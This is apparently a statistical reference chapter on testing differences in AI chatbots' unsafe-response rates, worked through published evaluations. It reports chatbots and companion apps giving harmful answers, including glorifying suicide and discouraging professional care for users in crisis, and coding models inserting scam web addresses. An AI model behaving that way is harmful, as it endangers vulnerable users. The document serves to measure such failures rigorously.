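Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe). Model A's answers to three questions get 2, 4 and 5, and Model B's answers to four other questions get 1, 2, 3 and 3. Pairing each of A's grades with each of B's gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which A's grade is higher, with each tie counted as half. A's 2 is higher than B's 1 and ties with B's 2, which adds 1.5. A's 4 and 5 are each higher than all four of B's grades, so U = 1.5 + 4 + 4 = 9.5.

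Dividing U by the number of pairs gives an effect size, here 9.5/12 = 0.79. In symbols, it is

P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y),

where X is a random score from the first group and Y a random score from the second. If someone picks one answer from each model at random, A's is the more severe 79% of the time, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 0 or 1 means that the groups don't overlap at all.

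Software usually gets U from ranks instead of pairs. *Intraday Seasonalities and Nonstationarity of Trading Volume in Financial Markets*, a study of stock trading, gives a common version of the formula: *Intraday Seasonalities and Nonstationarity of Trading Volume in Financial Markets* merges the two groups, ranks all the values and adds up the ranks T₁ in the first group, so that

U₁ = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − T₁.

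Tied values share the average of their ranks, so A's ranks are 2.5, 6 and 7, and T₁ is 15.5. The formula gives 12 + 6 − 15.5 = 2.5, which is the number of pairs that A loses. The two versions of U always add up to n₁n₂, and a reader needs to know which one a paper reports to work out the direction of the difference.

If the two groups have the same distribution, U averages n₁n₂/2, or 6 in the example. With N = n₁ + n₂ scores in total, its variance is

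(n₁n₂/12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))],

where t is the number of scores tied at a value and the sum runs over all tied values. The sum is the tie correction. It lowers the variance because a tied pair adds exactly half a point, whichever group each score belongs to. In the example, two values each have two tied scores, so the variance is 7.71 instead of 8. U is 3.5 above its mean, or 1.26 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.21 on the normal curve. That curve is rough for seven scores. An exact test lists all 35 ways of dividing the seven scores into groups of three and four, and 10 of them are at least as lopsided as this one, so the exact p-value is 0.29.

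*Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a 1999 comparison in which 11 statistics packages gave different results for the same Mann-Whitney test, mainly because they handled ties differently. In the example data, 19 of the 24 values were identical. Safety scores can also contain many ties, because a well-behaved model gets the lowest severity grade on nearly every question.

### Why it is not a test of medians

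*Analyzing lognormal data* explains that the Mann-Whitney test is a valid comparison of medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted relative to the other. Many guides, including *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, describe the test as a comparison of medians, but unsafe-response rates rarely meet the condition for this. They can't go below 0 or above 1, so rates near either end have less room to spread out than rates in the middle.

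*The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several counterexamples, and it is easy to build one for chatbots. Suppose platforms A and B have 30 characters each:

| | Characters and their unsafe-response rates | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 18 at 50%, 12 at 10% | 50% | 34% |
| Platform B | 5 at 60%, 25 at 20% | 20% | 27% |

A's character has the higher rate only when one of the 18 is paired with one of the 25. That happens in 18 × 25 = 450 of the 900 pairs, or half, so U equals its mean and the p-value is 1, even though the medians differ by 30 points.

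In HealthAdvice, every chatbot's median answer was acceptable, but the chatbots differed significantly in how often they gave problematic answers.

The Mann-Whitney test fits when the question is whether one group tends to score higher than the other. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, observe that researchers often start with a question this loose. An analyst who cares about the average rate, for example because it determines how many users receive harmful answers, should compare means.

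### Unequal spreads

The variance formula above assumes that the two groups have identical distributions. It can be badly wrong when the groups have an effect size of exactly 0.5 but different spreads. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* warns that the test can give a small p-value solely because the spreads differ, even when the means and medians are equal.

A Mann-Whitney test's risk of false alarms is greatest when the smaller group is the more variable one. Suppose platform A has 200 characters, all with rates between 45% and 55%, and platform B has 20, each equally likely to be below 40% or above 60%. Neither platform tends to score higher, but the p-value falls below 0.05 whenever 13 or more of B's characters are on the same side of A's range, which happens 26% of the time. If A had 20 characters and B had 200, the false-alarm rate would drop to about 0.02%, but the test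 would miss many real differences.

The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the uncertainty separately for each group. For each character on B, the analyst calculates the share of A's characters with lower rates, and does the same for A's characters against B's. The more these shares vary within a group, the more that group adds to the standard error. In the example, every character on B has a higher rate than either all of A's characters or none of them, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 characters on B. If 13 of them are above 60%, the effect size is 0.65, the Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.027, and the Brunner-Munzel p-value is 0.19. The Brunner-Munzel test also gives a confidence interval for the effect size, which here is 0.42 to 0.88.

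The Brunner-Munzel statistic can't be computed if the groups don't overlap, because all the shares within each group are then the same and the standard error it divides by is 0. The test also needs more than a handful of observations per group, as the companion-app example below shows.

### On binary scores, it is the chi-square test again

When every score is 0 or 1, the Mann-Whitney test adds nothing. Suppose that a of the n₁ answers in the first group are unsafe, and b of the n₂ in the second. Counting pairs, U differs from its mean by

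(a × n₂ − b × n₁)/2.

There are only two values, so nearly all the information is in the ties. Write K for the total number of unsafe answers and S for the number of safe ones. The tie-corrected variance then simplifies to

n₁n₂KS / (4(N − 1)).

Squaring the difference and dividing by this variance gives

(N − 1)(a × n₂ − b × n₁)² / (n₁n₂KS).

Pearson's χ² for the same two-by-two table has the same formula as the squared Mann-Whitney statistic, but with N in place of N − 1. The squared Mann-Whitney statistic is therefore χ² × (N − 1)/N. For the problematic answers of Claude and Llama in HealthAdvice, χ² is 23.68 and the squared Mann-Whitney statistic is 23.63 (own arithmetic).

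The tie correction is essential here. Without it, the statistic is about 3r(1 − r) times its correct value, where r is the overall unsafe-response rate. At a rate of 10%, the statistic is only 27% of what it should be, so an analyst using uncorrected software could easily miss a real difference.

The same result holds for three or more groups. The Kruskal-Wallis test, which *Statistics decrypted* describes as an extension of the Mann-Whitney test, ranks all the scores together and compares each group's average rank with the overall average. With tied ranks averaged, its statistic is

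H = (N − 1) × (variation in ranks between groups) / (total variation in ranks),

where both variations are sums of squares. On binary scores, that ratio is χ²/N, so H is again χ² × (N − 1)/N. For the problematic answers of all four HealthAdvice chatbots, H would be 25.99 instead of 26.02 (own arithmetic). Reporting both tests on the same binary scores would present one piece of evidence twice.

### Grades and ratings

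In HealthAdvice, a finer scale gave a smaller p-value than a two-way label. Physicians labelled each answer acceptable or problematic and also rated it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Draelos and colleagues report average ratings of 4.02 for Claude, 3.81 for Gemini, 3.75 for GPT-4o and 3.38 for Llama, with standard deviations of about 1. The Kruskal-Wallis H was 40.503. Under the null hypothesis, H roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups, which is 3 for these four models. The p-value is therefore about 0.000000008, compared with 0.00001 for the acceptable-or-problematic label (own arithmetic).

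A significant H, like a significant chi-square result for several groups, doesn't show which groups differ. Draelos and colleagues followed it with Dunn's test, which divides the difference between two chatbots' average ranks by its standard error. For every pair, Dunn's test uses the ranks from the joint ranking of all 888 answers, whereas separate Mann-Whitney tests would rank each pair's answers afresh. The p-values below include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by six, the number of comparisons, and caps it at 1. The right-hand column repeats the corrected p-values for the share of problematic answers.

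| Pair | Ratings, Dunn's test | Problematic answers, z-test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Llama | 0.000000003 | 0.000007 |
| Gemini and Llama | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 0.0005 | 0.065 |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The published figures are consistent with each other. When the p-values are divided by six and converted back to z-scores, Claude is 2.28 above GPT-4o, GPT-4o is 3.92 above Llama, and Claude is 6.20 above Llama. The first two gaps add up to the third, as they should when all comparisons use one ranking. The z-scores also reproduce H to within rounding (own arithmetic).

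GPT-4o's ratings were significantly better than Llama's, but the two did not differ significantly in their share of problematic answers, and GPT-4o gave slightly more answers labelled "unsafe". The ratings are more sensitive, but they also separate good answers from excellent ones. They are therefore evidence about the overall quality of the advice, and the "unsafe" label is more relevant for a reader worried about physical harm. Because the chatbots answered the same questions, the Friedman test would suit these ratings better than Kruskal-Wallis.

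Severity grades are not always more sensitive than a simple unsafe label. Suppose two chatbots answer 100 separate questions each, and each gives 80 harmless answers, graded 1. The first chatbot's 20 unsafe answers all get a 3, and the second's all get a 5. The unsafe-response rates are equal, so a chi-square test shows no difference. The Mann-Whitney test compares every answer from one chatbot with every answer from the other, but only 400 of those 10,000 pairs contain two unsafe answers. It therefore shows almost no difference, with an effect size of 0.52 and a p-value of 0.48, even though the second chatbot's failures are far worse.

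Comparing only the unsafe answers solves this, because the same chatbot's answer is more severe in all 400 of those pairs. The result then describes only how severe the failures are, so the analyst also has to report the unsafe-response rate. Otherwise, a chatbot with one severe failure in 1,000 answers would look worse than one with 500 moderate failures.

### One rate per product or character

The Mann-Whitney test is most useful when the unit of analysis is a product or a character, each with its own unsafe-response rate. A chi-square test can't take these rates as input, and pooling the underlying answers would treat each answer as a separate unit.

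Wei and colleagues used the test this way on the overall rates of 16 character platforms and 10 general-purpose models. The safest platform, LoveScape, had a rate just under 39%, and every general-purpose model was below 25%. The platform therefore has the higher rate in all 160 platform-model pairs, and the effect size is 1. Of the 5,311,735 ways to choose which 10 of the 26 products are the general-purpose models, only two separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The exact p-value is therefore about 0.0000004 (own arithmetic), well below the published bound of 0.001. Because the test uses only the order of the rates, the p-value would be the same if LoveScape's rate were 26%, and readers need the rates themselves to see the size of the gap.

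Two groups can overlap and still differ significantly. Wei and colleagues also compared the share of each product's safe answers that were outright refusals. This share was generally lower for character platforms (p = 0.002), although it was 28% for JanitorAI and below 10% for two general-purpose Llama models. On a third measure, how often an unsafe answer fell into a different harm category from the question, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.65).

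Wei and colleagues then used the character as the unit of analysis and compared each platform's popular characters with its randomly chosen ones. The popular characters had higher unsafe-response rates on 13 of the 16 platforms, significantly higher on 8 of them, and the largest differences in average rate were about 10 percentage points. Each character answered only 50 questions, so if its true rate is 65%, its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 7 points (own arithmetic). This noise makes real differences harder to detect, but it shouldn't favour either group, because Wei and colleagues assigned the questions to characters at random.

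For features with several possible values, such as gender or occupation, Wei and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test on characters from all platforms together. Some platforms are less safe than others, so they first subtracted the platform's overall rate from each character's rate. Without this step, an occupation common on an unsafe platform would have looked unsafe itself.

Gender was strongly significant overall, but the result mostly reflects characters to whom gender doesn't apply. Their rates averaged 3.7 points below their platforms' overall rates, while male characters averaged 2.1 points above. Wei and colleagues found no significant difference between female, male and non-binary characters, though a reader who saw only the Kruskal-Wallis result could easily have assumed there was one.

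The personality results need more caution. The test assumes that each observation belongs to one group, but the labelling allowed a character to have several traits. If a character counted as both cruel and vain, its rate entered the comparison twice, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

### Companion apps, product by product

MIRROR-Eval, the companion-app benchmark from Liao and colleagues, shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. The team, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each persona appears at two stages of a suicidal crisis, suicidal thoughts and an explicit plan. The judge model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the simulated conversations, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging professional care.

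With 10 conversations for each of the 12 combinations of persona and stage, every platform configuration has 120 conversations. Liao and colleagues call harm "high-intensity" when a conversation contains at least five flags. Their rates for the eight configurations are:

| Companion configurations | High-intensity harm | General models | High-intensity harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
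| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Replika | 76.7% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI configurations each have a higher rate than all four general models, which accounts for 12 of the 16 pairs. Replika has a higher rate than Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude but a lower one than Grok, which adds three more. U is therefore 15 out of a possible 16, and the effect size is 15/16, or 0.94.

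There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rates belong to companion configurations. One gives a U of 16, one gives 15, and two are equally extreme in the other direction, with U at 0 and 1. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057 (own arithmetic), slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Liao and colleagues instead counted conversations. They compared the pooled companion configurations with each general model and report χ² values from 15.72 for Grok to 223.11 for Claude, all with p-values below 0.001. They state that the Grok comparison uses a different score, based on conversations with any flag, and the Gemini value of 75.16 doesn't match the high-intensity rates, which would give 126. But the choice of score doesn't explain the contrast with 0.057. A chi-square test on high-intensity harm in all 480 companion and 480 general conversations gives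 241, far beyond what chance would produce (own arithmetic).

The chi-square result applies only to these particular configurations, and it assumes that the conversations are independent, although those with the same persona may resemble one another. The Mann-Whitney test is used to assess whether companion configurations tend to be more harmful than general models. It has only eight observations, one per configuration, and with Grok among the worst, that is too few to settle the question with this test. The p-value of 0.057 therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of product are equally safe.

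With groups this small, the exact p-value is the one to report, because the choice of method changes whether the result is significant. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.043, or 0.061 with a continuity correction, which moves U half a point towards its mean. The Brunner-Munzel test gives 0.003, which is lower than any exact test comparing two groups of four could give (own arithmetic).

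Using the average number of flags per conversation gives the same exact two-sided p-value, 0.057. Replika and Grok both average 12.0, so their pair counts as half and U is 15.5. Two of the 70 arrangements reach 15.5 and none exceeds it. At the planning stage, Grok's high-intensity rate was 100%, which no companion configuration could exceed, so the p-value for that stage can't be lower than 0.14 (all calculations are this report's own).

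Counting products instead of configurations weakens the result further. Combining the three Character.AI configurations gives a single rate of 88.1%. The companion product then has the higher rate in seven of the eight pairs, but the exact p-value rises to 4/15, or about 0.27 (own arithmetic).

### The smallest possible p-value

Even a perfect separation of two companion products from four general ones would not have been significant. If no scores are tied, the smallest two-sided p-value that an exact Mann-Whitney test can give is

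2 / (number of ways to choose n₁ units from n₁ + n₂).

| Units in each group | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.057 |
| 2 and 8 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

This is why, as *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* notes, the p-value always exceeds 0.05 when the two groups have seven or fewer observations in total. A larger total isn't always enough, because the balance between the groups also matters. Comparing two products with seven can't reach significance, since the smallest possible p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. A single product can reach significance only if it is compared with at least 40 others and is worse than all of them or better than all of them.

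An evaluator can calculate this limit before collecting data. More conversations per product would make each rate more precise but would not lower the limit. With two companion apps, the evaluator would need at least eight general products, and with three, at least five.

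## What changes when every model answers the same questions?

Chi-square and Mann-Whitney tests assume that the scores in one group give no information about the scores in the other. This is usually false when every model answers the same questions. If one HealthAdvice chatbot gave a problematic answer to a question, the others were more likely than usual to do the same, because the question was hard or the physician who judged all four answers was strict.

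This affects the standard error of the gap between two rates. An unpaired test adds the variances of the two models' rates. For shared questions, Miller gives the formula

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. An unpaired test leaves out the last term. If r is positive, its standard error is too large, and so is its p-value. At a correlation of 0.3, a chi-square test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 2% of the time, and it misses more real differences. Pairing at that correlation improves precision as much as adding 43% more questions (own arithmetic).

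The Mann-Whitney test can lose even more power. Suppose ten simulated users put the same questions to two companion apps. App B's unsafe-response rates for the ten users are 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 55%, and app A's rate is 2 points higher for every user. The Mann-Whitney test compares each of A's rates with all ten of B's, so the large differences between users hide the 2-point gap between apps. A has the higher rate in 55 of the 100 pairs, which gives a p-value of about 0.7. A user-by-user comparison finds that A is worse for all ten users. If the apps didn't differ, the chance of all ten gaps pointing the same way would be 2 in 1,024, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

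### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for binary scores. Suppose that, of n questions, b get an unsafe response only from model A and c only from model B. Questions that both models answer unsafely add equally to both totals, so only the b + c discordant questions contribute to the gap between the models' rates, which is (b − c)/n.

If the models are equally safe, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses, with an average of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. The distance between b and its average is (b − c)/2. Squaring this and dividing by the variance gives

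χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

which the analyst compares with the chi-square curve for 1 degree of freedom.

The exact form of the test counts coin-toss outcomes directly instead of using the curve. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, on answers to 15 questions that patients ask after a diagnosis of high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV). They asked ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3 each question three times, and five gynaecologists decided by majority vote whether each answer was potentially harmful. They judged 3 of ChatGPT's 45 answers and 7 of DeepSeek's 45 to be so. The researchers paired the answers by question and run number, and no pair contained two harmful answers. All ten harmful answers were therefore in discordant pairs, 7 where only DeepSeek's answer was harmful and 3 where only ChatGPT's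 was.

Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 176 have three heads or fewer (1 with none, 10 with one, 45 with two and 120 with three), and another 176 have seven or more. The p-value is therefore 352/1,024, or 0.344, as Hao and colleagues report. DeepSeek gave more than twice as many harmful answers, but two equally safe models would often produce a split this uneven.

Other versions of the test give quite different p-values for the same HPV counts. The chi-square form gives a statistic of 1.6 and a p-value of 0.21. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which replaces (b − c)² with (|b − c| − 1)². Here, that correction raises the p-value to 0.34, close to the exact p-value of 0.344. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, giving 0.344 − 120/1,024,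 or 0.23 (own arithmetic).

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and the continuity-corrected test 1.9%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, while the plain chi-square form averaged 4.3%, with a maximum of 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against ever reporting the exact or continuity-corrected version. Their averages include many scenarios with rates near 0 or 1, where all the tests produce few false alarms. The exact test is still common, and its one advantage is that its false-alarm rate is guaranteed never to exceed the intended level.

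McNemar's test compares rates, so a high p-value doesn't mean the two sets of answers agree. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, and the exact p-value is 1. But it changed its verdict on 7 of the 18, four in one direction and three in the other.

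### HealthAdvice as a paired comparison

Draelos and colleagues compared their four chatbots with unpaired tests, although every chatbot answered the same 222 questions. They also calculated the correlation between each pair of chatbots' labels, to see whether the chatbots did poorly on the same questions. All six correlations were between 0.26 and 0.38. These correlations and the published totals are enough to work out the discordant counts to within a few questions.

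Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of problematic answers from two chatbots on n questions. If the labels were unrelated, the chatbots would both fail on about n_A × n_B / n questions. A correlation of r raises this to

both = n_A × n_B / n + r × √(n_A(n − n_A) × n_B(n − n_B)) / n.

GPT-4o gave 70 problematic answers and Llama gave 96, so the formula for the number of questions on which both gave problematic answers is 30.3 + 51.1r, where r is the correlation. For correlations from 0.26 to 0.38, the possible whole numbers are 44 to 49. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

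| Questions with a problematic answer from | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both chatbots | 44 | 49 |
| Llama only | 52 | 47 |
| GPT-4o only | 26 | 21 |
| Neither | 100 | 105 |

The two discordant counts always differ by 26, the difference between the totals, so the overlap changes only their sum. McNemar's χ² is therefore between 26²/78 = 8.67 and 26²/68 = 9.94, and the p-value is between 0.0032 and 0.0016. Multiplying the p-value by six, the Bonferroni correction that Draelos and colleagues used, gives 0.019 to 0.010, compared with 0.065 from their unpaired test.

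The same steps for all six pairs give the following corrected p-values (own arithmetic).

| Pair | Unpaired, as published | Paired, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Llama | 0.000007 | below 0.000001 |
| Gemini and Llama | 0.003 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 0.065 | 0.010 to 0.019 |
| Claude and GPT-4o | 0.109 | 0.020 to 0.041 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.91 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Gemini and GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 |

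Llama did worse than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o did worse than Claude. Neither difference was significant in the published analysis, but both are now significant. The rates do not change, so the gap between GPT-4o and Llama is still 11.7 percentage points, but its 95% interval narrows from about 3–21 points to about 4–19.

These counts were reconstructed from published summaries, and the original labels for each question would replace the ranges with single values. The result for GPT-4o and Llama is fairly secure, because even the exact test gives a p-value of at most 0.026 after correction. The result for Claude and GPT-4o is closer to the 0.05 threshold. If both chatbots failed on only 26 of the same questions, the lowest overlap consistent with the summaries, the exact test gives 0.055. With an overlap of 27 or more, it gives 0.049 or less. The mid-p version gives about 0.040 even at the lowest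 overlap (own arithmetic).

### Several models at once

Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more models. For k models, let G be the number of unsafe answers from each model, and let L be the number of models that answered a given question unsafely. Then

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(G − average G)² / Σ L(k − L),

where the top sum runs over models and the bottom sum over questions. The analyst compares Q with the chi-square curve for k − 1 degrees of freedom. A question that all the models answered safely, or all unsafely, adds nothing to the bottom sum. For any other question, L(k − L) is the number of pairs of models that disagree on it. The bottom sum is therefore the number of discordant questions added up over all pairs of models, and with two models Q is exactly McNemar's χ².

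In the invented response matrix at the start of this reference, models A, B and C gave 5, 1 and 3 unsafe answers. The average is 3, so the top of the formula is 3 × 2 × (4 + 4 + 0) = 48. A and B disagree on four questions, A and C on four, and B and C on two, so the bottom is 10. Q is therefore 4.8, and with 2 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.09, although the chi-square curve is only a rough guide with six questions.

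For HealthAdvice, the numerator of Q is 14,817. Draelos and colleagues report that all four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to 9. On each of the other 133, the chatbots split three to one, which counts as three disagreements, or two to two, which counts as four. The total is therefore at least 399, and the correlations imply that it is at most 431. Dividing 14,817 by these limits puts Q between 34.4 and 37.1, compared with 26.0 for the unpaired chi-square (own arithmetic). The unpaired test was already significant overall, so pairing matters here mainly for locating the differences.

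Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, used Cochran's Q from the start. They put 53 questions about survival, recurrence and treatment to five chatbots through their public web pages. Five raters, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, decided by majority vote whether it was unsafe, for example because it predicted a definite survival time or played down the need for professional care.

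| Chatbot | Unsafe answers out of 53 | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 11 | 20.8% |
| Copilot | 12 | 22.6% |
| Doubao | 16 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 37.7% |

Jiang and colleagues report a Q of 14.089 with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.007. The published counts give a numerator of 2,536, and dividing it by 14.089 gives 180 disagreements, a whole number, as a count should be (own arithmetic). They then ran McNemar tests on all ten pairs of chatbots, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Only the difference between Gemini and DeepSeek remained significant (p = 0.023). These results suggest that the five chatbots are not equally safe on these questions and that Gemini did better than DeepSeek, but they don't establish the order of the three in between.

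### Ranking models pair by pair

With more questions, pairwise tests can separate models whose rates are close. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models asked for ordinary computer code would include web addresses belonging to scams. Its benchmark contains 1,377 coding requests that had led all four older models tested to include such addresses. Seven models released in 2025 also included them, at rates from 12.9% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) to 47.3% (DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1). The set is deliberately hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

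Near the bottom of the ranking, DeepSeek's rate of 47.3% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's 44.4% have overlapping confidence intervals, and an unpaired chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.14 (own arithmetic). McNemar's test, which is paired, gives a χ² of 8.593 and a p-value of 0.003. The models' totals of unsafe responses differ by 39, so they must have had different outcomes on 39²/8.593 = 177 requests. They had the same outcome on the other 1,200, and the correlation between their scores is about 0.74 (own arithmetic). For a similar reason, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against judging differences by whether separate intervals overlap. However, the p-value of 0.003 applies to one comparison chosen in advance. Seven models make 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would raise it to 0.07.

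Pairwise tests don't always produce a clear ranking. Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek differed significantly from each other, but Qwen3-Coder, whose rate lies between theirs, did not differ significantly from either. These results are consistent because a non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal.

The comparison at the top of the ranking depends on how the analyst treats missing code. Gemini-2.5-Pro produced malicious code for 91 requests where GPT-5 did not, and GPT-5 did so for 216 where Gemini did not, which gives a χ² of 50.896. But Gemini's content filter blocked 553 requests, and Chen and colleagues counted a blocked request as not malicious. When they repeated the test on the 637 requests for which all seven models wrote code, the gap between the two models fell from 9.1 points to 3.3, and χ² fell to 3.173, with a p-value of 0.075 (own arithmetic). Gemini is clearly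 safer in terms of how often a request ends in malicious code, but the evidence doesn't show which model is safer when both write code.

### Severity grades and other graded scores

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the paired counterpart of the Mann-Whitney test. For each question, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's, drops the differences of zero, and ranks the rest by absolute size. The statistic is the sum of the ranks for differences in one direction. In the invented example below, a judge graded both models' answers to seven questions on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe).

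| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Rank by size | 5 | 2 | dropped | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The three differences of size 1 share ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets the average of 2. B was worse on only one question, which has rank 2, and the ranks of the questions on which A was worse add up to 19. If the models didn't differ, each of the six differences would be equally likely to have either sign, which makes 64 possible patterns. Four of them give B a rank sum of 2 or less, and four are as extreme the other way, so the p-value is 8/64, or 0.125. A test that used only the directions, five against one, would give 0.22. The signed-rank test gives a lower value because the one difference against B was among the smallest.

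That extra sensitivity comes from ranking the differences, which assumes that a step from 1 to 3 is larger than a step from 4 to 5. This may not be true of severity grades. The test also requires the differences to be symmetric around zero when the models don't differ. Neither assumption matters for binary scores, because every nonzero difference has the same size, and the large-sample signed-rank test becomes McNemar's test.

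Hao and colleagues applied the signed-rank test to their experts' safety ratings. ChatGPT averaged 4.29 out of 5 and DeepSeek 4.02, with a p-value of 0.004, or 0.010 after correction for the five qualities rated. The effect size (rank-biserial correlation) was 0.54, meaning that differences in ChatGPT's favour made up 77% of the total rank sum (own arithmetic). The ratings showed a difference that the counts of harmful answers, 7 against 3, were too small to show. But the ratings also reflect milder faults, since a rating can drop from 5 to 4 without any risk of harm. Both analyses treat the three answers to each question as separate pairs, so the 45 pairs overstate the independent evidence.

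For three or more models, the Friedman test ranks the models within each question, from 1 to k, and adds up each model's ranks over the n questions. If the models don't differ, each rank sum R should be near n(k + 1)/2. The statistic is

12 × Σ(R − n(k + 1)/2)² / (nk(k + 1)),

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Tied scores need a correction, which most software applies. With that correction, the Friedman statistic for binary scores is the same as Cochran's Q.

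A Friedman test ranks the models within each question, which removes the effects of hard questions and strict judges. If a physician had marked every HealthAdvice answer one point lower, the ranks would have changed in the Kruskal-Wallis test that Draelos and colleagues used, but not in a Friedman test. The published averages are not enough to reanalyze the ratings as paired data, although the problematic-answer counts can be reanalyzed that way.

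Jiang and colleagues used Friedman tests for their graded scores and reported an effect size, Kendall's W, which is the Friedman statistic divided by n(k − 1) for n questions and k chatbots. W is 1 if the chatbots rank in the same order on every question and near 0 if the order changes at random. It was 0.884 for accuracy but only 0.07 for the safe and unsafe labels (own calculation), partly because most of the chatbots tied with safe answers on many questions. The chatbots therefore ranked in much the same order on accuracy from question to question, but not on safety.

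### When pairing gains little

Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same questions. In the lung-cancer study, they hardly did. There were 180 disagreements across the ten pairs of chatbots, compared with about 197 expected if their failures had been unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.09. An unpaired chi-square test would have given a p-value of 0.011 instead of 0.007 (own arithmetic).

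The pair that Jiang and colleagues found to differ, DeepSeek and Gemini, also shows this. With the continuity-corrected test, the adjusted p-value of 0.023 is consistent with 18 questions on which only DeepSeek was unsafe and 3 on which only Gemini was. Both would then have been unsafe on 2 questions, almost exactly the number expected if their failures were unrelated (own arithmetic).

In the HPV study, accounting for pairing raised the p-value slightly, from 0.18 with an unpaired chi-square test to 0.21 with the chi-square form of McNemar's test (own calculation). No pair contained two harmful answers, so the correlation between the models' harmful answers was negative (−0.11). If the correlation were strongly negative, an unpaired test would give too many false positives.

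A low correlation can mean that the models have different weaknesses, or that their answers vary from run to run. Miller points out that the random variation in one model's scores is uncorrelated with that in another's, so pairing helps only through shared question difficulty. Averaging several answers per question reduces the random variation and so raises the correlation. In Wang's data, models with similar overall accuracy tended to succeed on the same questions, so pairing should help most where the gap between two models is small and hard to measure.

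Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, a paired test is the sensible default for shared questions. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error. If a paper reports only separate rates, readers can't run the paired test. It could be reconstructed for HealthAdvice only because Draelos and colleagues reported the correlations.

### Why categories cannot be paired

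A paired test is appropriate only when there is a reason to match each answer with a particular other answer. The twelfth fraud question and the twelfth self-harm question share only their position in a list, which is no reason to pair their answers.

Software will still run McNemar's test when the questions aren't matched. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 50 fraud questions and 10 of 50 self-harm questions, and an analyst pairs the questions by row number. The discordant counts always differ by 10, but their sum can range from 10 to 30, depending on how many unsafe answers share a row. χ² can therefore range from 3.3 (p = 0.07) to 10 (p = 0.002), and sorting the spreadsheet differently could make the result significant. The ordinary chi-square test gives 4.76 (p = 0.03) in every order.

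## How is a null distribution simulated from resampled questions?

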